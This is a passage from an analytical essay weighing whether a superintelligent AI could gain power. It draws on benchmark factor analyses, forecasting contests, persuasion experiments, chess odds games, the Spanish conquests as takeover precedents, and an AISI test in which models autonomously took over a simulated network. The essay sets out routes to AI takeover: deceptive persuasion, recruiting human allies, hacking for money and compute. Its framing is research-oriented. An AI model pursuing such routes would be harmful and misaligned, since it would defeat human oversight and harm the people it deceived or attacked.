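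A common factor can have more than one cause. Some psychologists have identified *g* with a specific property, such as the brain's speed. Others think that different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, or that abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics. Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming and sit-ups too, but fitness has many ingredients, and it does not equip a person to survive in every environment, such as on Venus.

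Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on language models, with each model as a test-taker. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with people as mathematical, not cognitive. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did an early analysis of 591 models. More recent analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Zhu studied configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

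| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives a similar figure of almost 70 percent. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because researchers used different methods. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that some methods separate out the random error in each test and others do not. But all the figures are higher than the usual range for people.

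Part of the reason is that AI has improved over time. If children aged five to fifteen took tests in reading, arithmetic and the high jump, their scores on all three would be correlated, because older children do better at all three. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the models' common factor. Controlling for date reduced the factor's share of the tests' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adds that many of these benchmarks measure the same thing.

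Krakauer thinks the common factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models released since September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. The later figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, and with so few, the first factor must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are unrelated. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

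However, one factor does not capture everything. Researchers have found between one and eight factors, partly because they use different rules for which ones to count. When Zhu predicted models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the others, using several factors worked slightly better than using one, but only with some prediction methods. The additional factors explained about an additional 4 percent of the variance in scores.

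Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or long tasks with tools, and they did not form a separate factor. A model that does better on academic tests therefore usually does better on these too. This is good evidence that one number is enough to roughly rank today's models, but weaker evidence about success outside a test, where nobody gives the model everything it needs and people may refuse to cooperate.

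### Jagged profiles

Models' scores on different tests can share a strong common factor even if the models' abilities are very unlike people's. For example, three generations of a model might score 90, 95 and 99 on a mathematics test, and 10, 20 and 28 on a test of household chores with a robot arm. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation. But if an average person scores 40 in mathematics and 95 at chores, every generation is far above human level in mathematics and far below it at chores.

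This is called a jagged profile. Genewein and colleagues expect AI progress to be jagged too, and think that the first AI to match a typical person at most mental tasks will already be superhuman at many of them. Such a system's overall level is a poor guide to what it can accomplish, because many plans fail if any one step fails. Suppose a plan has five steps that must all succeed. An AI that succeeds 99 percent of the time at four steps and 10 percent of the time at the fifth will complete the plan about 10 percent of the time. One that succeeds 80 percent of the time at every step will complete it about 33 percent of the time, although its average is slightly lower. The jagged AI can make up for its weakness if it can get a person or another program to do the fifth step.

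Measured ability also depends on the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation that Chollet co-founded, uses interactive puzzles without instructions to test how well a system can work out an unfamiliar task. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the foundation's verified results, which Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same model scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup.

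Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard setup. That is higher than Astra's score in the same setup, but Astra's best score is higher than Claude's. Neither comparison shows which model is more intelligent, because each score depends on the setup as well as the model.

Chollet's distinction between learning and built-in knowledge suggests two ways to interpret the gap of almost 30 points. If the adapted setup contained hints about how to solve the puzzles, some of the credit belongs to the engineers who wrote it. If it only helped the model keep track of what it had already tried, the standard setup had understated the model's ability. Either way, AI went from almost complete failure to a perfect score in eight months on a test designed to resist memorised skill. Because the score was perfect, the test can no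 longer measure how much harder a puzzle Astra could have solved.

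## How much better than people can a mind be?

A perfect score on a set of puzzles doesn't show how far a mind could surpass people, and on some tasks there may be little room for improvement. If people with good tools already forecast events and persuade others about as well as possible, a superintelligence would have little advantage in the tasks that bring power, however easily it proved theorems. But if people are far from the best possible performance at these tasks, a smarter mind could have a large advantage with the same information.

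Chess shows how large the advantage can be. Both players see the whole board, so their play depends only on how well they work out the consequences of each move. The best programs have ratings of roughly 3,600, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. The rating system predicts the weaker player's share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating gap / 400))

With a gap of 700 rating points, the person would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. The figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. At the other extreme, no mind can predict a fair coin toss better than chance. In slides on his Knight Institute essay with Kapoor, Narayanan says that computation limits performance in chess but knowledge limits it in medical research.

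### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the part of a prediction error that no reasoning can remove, given the data available. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the data support a probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, then:

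expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Better reasoning can reduce only the second term, at best to zero. Suppose the evidence gives a president a 70 percent chance of re-election. A forecaster who says 60 percent has an expected score of 0.22, and a perfect reasoner has 0.21. Now suppose a pollster publishes a new survey, which would raise the president's chance to 90 percent with probability two-thirds and otherwise lower it to 30 percent. The perfect reasoner's expected score falls to 0.13. This improvement of 0.08 is eight times what the forecaster would gain from perfect reasoning. Reasoning matters far more to a bad forecaster. Someone who says 20 percent before the survey has an expected score of 0.46, which perfect reasoning would lower to 0.21.

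In real forecasting, though, nobody knows *p*. A string of digits looks random until someone recognises it as part of pi and can predict every digit that follows. The best human forecasters may likewise be missing patterns in what they take for bad luck. The clearest way to show that they missed one is to make better forecasts from the same data.

### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor guessed in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people already perform close to the limit at many important tasks. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

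Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines dominate chess because of their speed, which most tasks don't require. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people keep overall control. Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for minor human failings, such as limited patience or poor calibration. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, the events he calls 90 percent likely happen only 80 percent of the time.

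Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, agreed that some forecasting error is irreducible but saw no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. He argued that there is no single human level, since the most skilled person in a city of a million will usually surpass the most skilled in a village of a hundred. Methods also improve. In 1980, he suggested, Narayanan and Kapoor would have taken professional pundits as the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and the forecasting platform Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Alexander compared treating human performance as the limit to seeing that the fastest person runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. He conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example, since the room for improvement there might be small.

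Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data and training move the limit. On their site, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that forecasting needs fairly little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the data. Alexander's history fits this view about as well as his own, because the gains he lists came from selecting people, training them and combining their forecasts. But the supposed limits in that history turned out not to be real, which is a good reason to test the next one.

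### Forecasting contests in 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest, open to people and machines, with about fifty questions such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the United States will attack Iran. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring of 2026 and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. By September an AI had won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and another AI had come second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). With only about fifty questions, luck strongly affects who wins.

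Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and ten of the best bots answer the same questions. Metaculus combines each group's answers into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the probabilities the teams gave to what actually happened:

bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table gives the results for each season from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column shows what each score would mean on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 60 percent.

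| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent probability from the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from chance. Wilson's significance test implies that the true difference could be about six points in either direction. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

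Other evidence also points to a near tie. ForecastBench is a continuously updated test of forecasting ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, but the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. Within a year, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged the AI systems to be close to the top human level. He works with Preseen, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

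Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with a trained team without clearly passing it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting. But AI would also tie with people for a while if it were on its way past them. The essay offers chess as a parallel. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and about ten years later the best players no longer had a realistic chance against the best programs. If the bots' score stays near zero for several seasons while the models keep improving, that will be good evidence of a limit near the human level. A score of +10 would be strong evidence against one. Many of the Metaculus questions are about business or technology, so a fair test of the prediction would also have to score the geopolitical ones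 separately.

Market prices may show another kind of limit. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems, had reliably beaten the price they were given. Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since luck alone would make about 26 of 527 look significant at the usual 5 percent level. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price may already reflect nearly everything anyone can infer from public information, or today's forecasters, human and artificial, may all be missing the same things.

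A test of earnings forecasts looks more favourable to AI. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reported that forecasts from a start-up called Samaya beat Wall Street's 40 times out of 50. But in a typical quarter about three quarters of large American companies earn more than analysts expected, partly because managers encourage low estimates, so someone who added a little to every estimate could beat Wall Street's forecasts 37 or 38 times out of 50.

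Most of these contests test forecasts of what will happen, but a mind that wants power has to know what would happen if it acted. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but he lists such conditional forecasts as an open problem. One of his examples is how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These forecasts are hard to check because the Democrats either win or lose, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Learning to make them is also hard, for machines as much as for people.

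### Persuasion at someone's expense

Few persuasion experiments ask participants to give anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss tests of language models in which people only had to say whether they believed a claim, or at most give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. They argue that such tests provide little evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

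A much larger experiment has the same limitation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The set-up designed for maximum persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the opinions of people who heard no such arguments. The effect grew slowly with model size. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, so a thousand times as much would add about 5. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more. The most persuasive models also made more factual claims, and a larger share of their claims were false.

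*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots before three elections. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Effects on opposing voters were around 10 points in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part. These are large effects for political persuasion, but people give up nothing by changing their minds about a candidate, and none of the experiments compared the AI with trained human persuaders.

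An experiment with 1,242 people came closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor meant. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz-takers followed the AI about 68 percent of the time and the human persuaders about 60 percent. Those the AI steered towards wrong answers earned less as a result.

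This result refutes the prediction only if acting "against their own self-interest" includes being deceived about the facts. The quiz-takers lost money because they believed something false and thought they were helping themselves. Fraudsters take people's savings in the same way, so this kind of deception is a realistic route to power. Getting people to do something they know will hurt them is harder, and none of these experiments tested this. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or salespeople, and the sums were small. The quiz is evidence that a model from 2024 was already more persuasive than ordinary people, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction remains largely untested.

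### Chaos and the weather

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that gave 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. The new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one, because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *d* days, then:

days of useful forecast = *d* × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

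*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) estimated that making the starting measurements ten times more accurate would extend daily forecasts by up to five days. At that rate, errors double about every day and a half. If a forecaster's temperatures are wrong by 0.1 degrees at the start, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 6.4 degrees, the error has to double six times, which takes nine days. Each extra day requires starting measurements about 1.6 times as precise, and ten extra days require measurements about 100 times as precise. To forecast the temperature on a particular day a year ahead, the measurements would have to be about 10⁷¹ times as precise, which the random motion of air molecules makes impossible. The real requirement is even stricter, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. The paper estimated that useful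 daily forecasts now reach about ten days ahead, and that even nearly perfect models and starting measurements would extend them only to about two weeks.

A better mind can still improve on current forecasts within that limit. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares the model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the center had, by as much as 30 percent at five days, and had roughly matched the center in predicting their strength.

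The hurricane model outperformed the center's forecasters, who are trained and have excellent tools, which is a reason not to assume that such people have reached the limit in other fields. DeepMind trained it on decades of weather and storm records, and it gained its advantage by getting more out of existing data. The gain is about one day, which is enough to save lives in an evacuation but not nearly enough to predict where a hurricane will strike next year.

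Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. A sailor cannot forecast the waves an hour ahead but can cross an ocean by repeatedly correcting course. A mind that observes often and reacts quickly can likewise reach a goal without predicting every step. Chaos is a greater obstacle to a plan that can't be adjusted for months after it starts.

### Limits from physics and computation

Some limits would apply to any machine. Genewein and colleagues include Landauer's principle among the limits on a superintelligence. It sets the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. That is tiny, but it adds up when a computer has to try a huge number of possibilities. For example, a common form of encryption uses 256-bit keys, of which there are about 10⁷⁷. A computer that tried them all, erasing just one bit per key, would use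 more energy than the sun gives off in 10²² years.

No amount of intelligence makes that search feasible, but a clever attacker could still succeed by finding a mistake in the software or tricking an employee into revealing the key.

Results about computational complexity, the time and memory that problems require, need similar care because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, they often describe the worst case, while approximate methods do well in practice. Finding the shortest route through many points is a hard problem in general, yet in 2006 mathematicians proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Some supposed limits are also only conjectures. One is the exponential time hypothesis, that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already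 produced candidate refutations of it.

Other limits are proven and permanent. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Generals and chief executives can't do this either, but they can do their jobs without it.

### Diminishing returns in an open world

Francis Heylighen, a complexity researcher at the Free University of Brussels, has used such limits to argue that a superintelligence would be much less powerful than people fear. Heylighen (2026) calculates in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. The real world has no fixed list of moves. An AI trying to eliminate every obstacle to its plans would have to consider rust, termites, lightning and software bugs, along with the side effects of each remedy. Replacing wood with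 metal stops the termites, but the metal can rust. Heylighen concludes that no mind could complete such a task.

This is a good argument that no mind could make a perfect plan, but a much weaker one that no mind could make a better plan than ours. Chess programs beat everyone without examining anything like 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Heylighen himself explains that good rules of thumb let a player ignore nearly all the possibilities. To defeat people, an AI would not need to remove every obstacle, only the most important ones.

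In his other argument, published in August 2026, Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at proving theorems, writing code or playing chess. But he expects diminishing returns for societies, markets and the weather, because the supply of reliable data to reason from is limited. Crime statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime at what moment, since nobody has data on everyone's feelings and circumstances.

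The results of 2026 only partly support Heylighen. Within a year, AI went from well behind professional forecasters to level with them, and it also beat the official hurricane forecasts. These are the kinds of fields where he expects extra reasoning to help least, yet human forecasts evidently still had room for improvement. But both gains are modest compared with AI's lead over people in chess, as he would expect.

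A modest advantage can still add up if a mind can use it often. Suppose a trader makes bets that pay even money and wins 52 percent of them. After 1,000 bets the trader has about a 90 percent chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 the trader is almost certain to be. The trader also needs enough money to survive the early losses. A trader who starts with enough for only ten bets has about a 45 percent chance of eventually losing everything, but with enough for a hundred, the chance falls to about 1 in 3,000.

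## Can skill make up for a lack of resources?

A skilled trader who starts with too little money can go broke before a small advantage pays off. An AI that wanted power could face the same problem on a larger scale, since it might have no money, allies or legal rights of its own, while the people and companies around it have all three. The strong and weak theses differ on whether a smart enough AI could obtain what it lacked.

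Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence could make up for a lack of resources with skill, but other cases offer indirect evidence. Researchers have measured how much further clever people get in life than others, a computer playing without its queen has beaten chess masters, and a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. AI systems have begun to provide more direct evidence.

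### Test scores and careers

People who score well on intelligence tests tend to get more education, better jobs and higher pay. The sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined studies that tested young people's intelligence and followed them into adulthood. In this analysis, reprinted in his dissertation *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015), intelligence correlated at about 0.55 with education, 0.45 with occupational status and only 0.20 with income. Intelligence did not predict success overwhelmingly better than school grades or parents' social position. Strenze describes an ability as the potential to do something, given enough motivation and opportunity.

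Some of these correlations could reflect upbringing, since clever children often have educated parents. To account for this, *More than General Intelligence* (Edwards and DeYoung, 2026) compared siblings who grew up with the same parents, using two large American samples. It measured specific abilities, such as technical knowledge, after separating out the general factor *g*. The sibling who did better on these in youth tended to have more education, a higher income and a higher-status job later.

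The correlation between cognitive ability and job performance is also modest. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22. Earlier estimates, based on twentieth-century data, were 0.51 and 0.31. If ability and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 means that someone who outscores 98 percent of people on an ability test will, on average, do the job better than about 67 percent of them. At a correlation of 0.51, the figure is about 85 percent.

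The lower figure is disputed. Employers have usually turned away many low scorers, so the people they hire have similar scores, and ability seems to matter less among them than it would among all applicants. Researchers try to correct for this, but *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* argues that the recent estimates correct too little.

Income at the very top is more relevant to power. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory cognitive test for military service. Higher earners had higher scores up to about €60,000 a year. Above that income, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about 84 percent of people score. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

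Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no such plateau in Finland or Norway, where they studied more than 350,000 men per country. Average ability scores rose most steeply among the highest earners, according to their abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery in an earlier draft on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023).

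The studies agree more closely on how intelligent top earners are. If earnings depended on test scores alone, the top 1 percent of earners would also be the top 1 percent of scorers and average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. In Sweden, they averaged about one standard deviation above it. In Finland, Terviö found that they scored around the 80th percentile on average, and that a test of traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation showed a very similar pattern. Inventors stood out more for their intelligence. About 7 percent of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning had filed patents, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median.

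### Turning a little money into a lot

Wealth bears more directly than salary on whether skill can make up for starting with little, because investors can reinvest their gains to earn more, while a salary shows what an employer will pay for someone's abilities. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The different returns to cognitive ability in the labor and capital markets*, found that cognitive ability predicted Swedes' income from capital, such as dividends, almost three times as well as it predicted their earnings from work. The difference remained substantial after they controlled for education, savings, inheritance and family background. People with higher ability also earned higher returns on their wealth.

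Intelligence appears to help less in American data. According to Scientific American, the economist Jay Zagorsky found that each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year but not with greater wealth, and some very clever people got into financial difficulties.

A more skilled investor can take a long time to catch up with someone who started with more money. Suppose a clever investor earns 7 percent a year and an ordinary one earns 5 percent, and both reinvest everything. If the clever investor starts with half as much money, catching up takes about 37 years. If she starts with a hundredth as much, it takes about 244 years. Earning 50 percent a year would cut that to about 13 years, though returns that high become harder to sustain as the sums grow and other traders react.

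An AI might have a far larger advantage in ability than any person has, and the correlations found in people don't rule out a large effect. A correlation depends on both how much ability matters and how widely it varies. Suppose the correlation between ability and income is 0.2. If ability varied ten times as widely, and each unit of it added as much income as before, the correlation would rise to about 0.9. No one knows whether each unit would keep adding as much. The Swedish plateau suggests it might not, but the Finnish and Norwegian results suggest it might.

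The people in these studies also had advantages that an AI would lack. Even the poorest of them could sign a contract, open a bank account and call the police if somebody robbed them. An AI, however, could make many copies of itself.

### Chess without a queen

Chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces can measure how much skill makes up for a missing resource. Under the rating formula, each 400-point lead in rating multiplies the ratio between the players' expected scores by ten, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A player with an 800-point lead is therefore expected to score about 100 times as much as the opponent, or 0.99 per game. A handicap worth 700 rating points reduces the lead to 100 and the expected score to 0.64.

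| Value of the handicap | Lead that remains | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0.99 |
| 400 points | 400 | 0.91 |
| 700 points | 100 | 0.64 |
| 800 points | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 points | −200 | 0.24 |

These figures are only illustrative, because a missing piece has no fixed value in rating points. A beginner with an extra queen can still lose to a grandmaster, but another grandmaster with an extra queen would almost always win.

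The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, have arranged many games of this kind. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes one against Awonder Liang. A TalkChess forum discussion, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, includes a result against Fabiano Caruana, who played for the world championship in 2018. In all three, the engine started without one of its knights. In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the engine started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight.

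| Opponent | Engine's handicap | Time for each player | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Liang | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8 out of 10 |
| Liang | Knight | Longer games | 1.5 out of 4 |
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 out of 18 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 |

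Lenderman's result implies that the engine was still about 280 rating points stronger than a grandmaster after giving him a knight. The queen-for-knight handicap is much larger, about six pawns by the usual count. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games against the engine with this handicap at the speed shown in the table. Only Xiong, one of the world's best fast-chess players, won more points than he lost, and he had a losing record on his first day. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the engine on his home computers, wrote that players who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.

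More time helps the human players. Liang won none of his ten fastest games, but he won one of the four longer ones and drew the other three. Kaufman expected the engine's queen-for-knight results to get noticeably worse with each added minute. A person with extra pieces usually has a winning position, and more time makes it easier to avoid mistakes that would lose it.

The side with more resources can also play in a way that leaves less room for skill. In an earlier match, the grandmaster David Smerdon had an extra knight against the engine Komodo. Smerdon explains in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he won by keeping the position blocked, which gave the engine few chances to calculate better than he did. People worried about an AI could likewise choose slow, simple procedures over fast ones they understood less well.

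Engines have since improved, partly because Leela's developers trained a version for games in which it starts behind. This taught it to set problems for an opponent who makes mistakes, which is a different skill from finding the best move against perfect play. A handicap that let a player beat one engine may therefore not be enough against the next.

Chess may still overstate how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. The rules are fixed, and the engine has practised the same game millions of times. Its opponent can't call for help, switch the engine off or add pieces. Even without a queen, the engine still has most of its pieces, whereas with only a king it could not checkmate anyone, however well it played.

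But chess could also understate what a smart agent can do. Chess players can only move their own pieces, while an agent in the real world can borrow money, recruit people, even from the opponent's side, and look for an opponent's weaknesses outside the contest.

### Conquerors with small armies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that small groups have conquered large parts of the world by combining a technological advantage with good strategy. He warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

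The Spanish armies were certainly small. According to *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a chapter from a Macmillan history textbook, Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon. Francisco Pizarro led 168 men and 67 horses against the Inca empire, according to another Macmillan textbook. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had some 40,000 soldiers nearby when Pizarro's men ambushed him. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom in gold and executed him anyway.

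One episode supports the strong thesis particularly well. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés captured Narváez in a night attack and persuaded most of the soldiers to join him.

Historians give a broader explanation of the conquests. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* mentions the conquistadors' boldness, but also their firepower, their horses and the divisions within both empires. Smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital Tenochtitlán and greatly weakened its army. Most of the troops who besieged the city with Cortés were Indigenous people who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. Cortés's side was therefore much less outnumbered than the size of the Spanish expedition suggests.

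Kokotajlo's third example partly answers the point about disease. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured important ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. New diseases did not help him there, but he had well-armed ships, and he held harbours that the ships could supply rather than inland empires. He also failed to take Aden in 1513.

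Studying only the winners is also misleading. In 1528 Narváez, the commander Cortés had beaten, marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. A fair estimate of what a small expedition can achieve would have to include all the failures.

There is no reason to think that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they defeated. They had better weapons, more immunity to disease and more relevant knowledge. Pizarro, for example, knew how Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler, and Atahualpa apparently did not. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small force can exploit divisions among its opponents, but only indirect evidence about intelligence. An AI could use the same strategy if some people expected to gain by helping it. It might have more trouble surprising its opponents, because news of an attempt in one country could reach all others within minutes.

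Winning did not bring Cortés or Pizarro lasting power. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, and Spanish rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541. Spain ruled Mexico and Peru for about three centuries, with officials, settlers and supplies that a few hundred adventurers could not have provided.

### An AI breaks into a network

Hacking, one of the superpowers on Bostrom's list, might let an AI get money and computers without anyone's consent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had spent five months building the network with strong protections and had not planted any way in.

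Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. This result suggests that its true success rate under these conditions is at least about 78 percent. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to get all the way through a smaller, weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

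The test conditions favoured the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and the network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. The models only had to reach one narrow goal.

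A test of two real American organisations shows why the missing security team matters. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks by human experts from the US government's cybersecurity agency. The experts got into both organisations. Staff at the water facility quickly noticed, isolated the intruders and stopped them from going further, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. An attacker as skilled as GPT-6.2 Astra might still have got past the water facility's staff, but AISI's result can't show whether it would.

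Real products have also proved harder than the simulated network. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes testing the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones and none at the highest level. Outside such tests, AI agents have entered organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI has referred publicly to one such case, at the AI platform Hugging Face.

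A run costs $168, so an attacker doesn't need to succeed often. If only one attempt in a hundred worked against real, defended networks, a success would cost $16,800 on average, which a small criminal group could afford. This is strong evidence that skill can now replace money and staff in gaining access. But the $168 covers only running the model. OpenAI also paid for the chips, data and researchers used to create it, so the skill itself took very large resources to produce.

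Breaking into computers can bring in money. Criminals who lock up organisations' data collected more than a billion dollars in ransoms in 2023. But none of these gangs has taken over a country, and police have arrested members of many of them or seized their servers or money. Access to a company's computers lasts only until someone changes the passwords, disconnects the machines or restores them from a backup. The company's staff also don't have to follow the intruder's orders.

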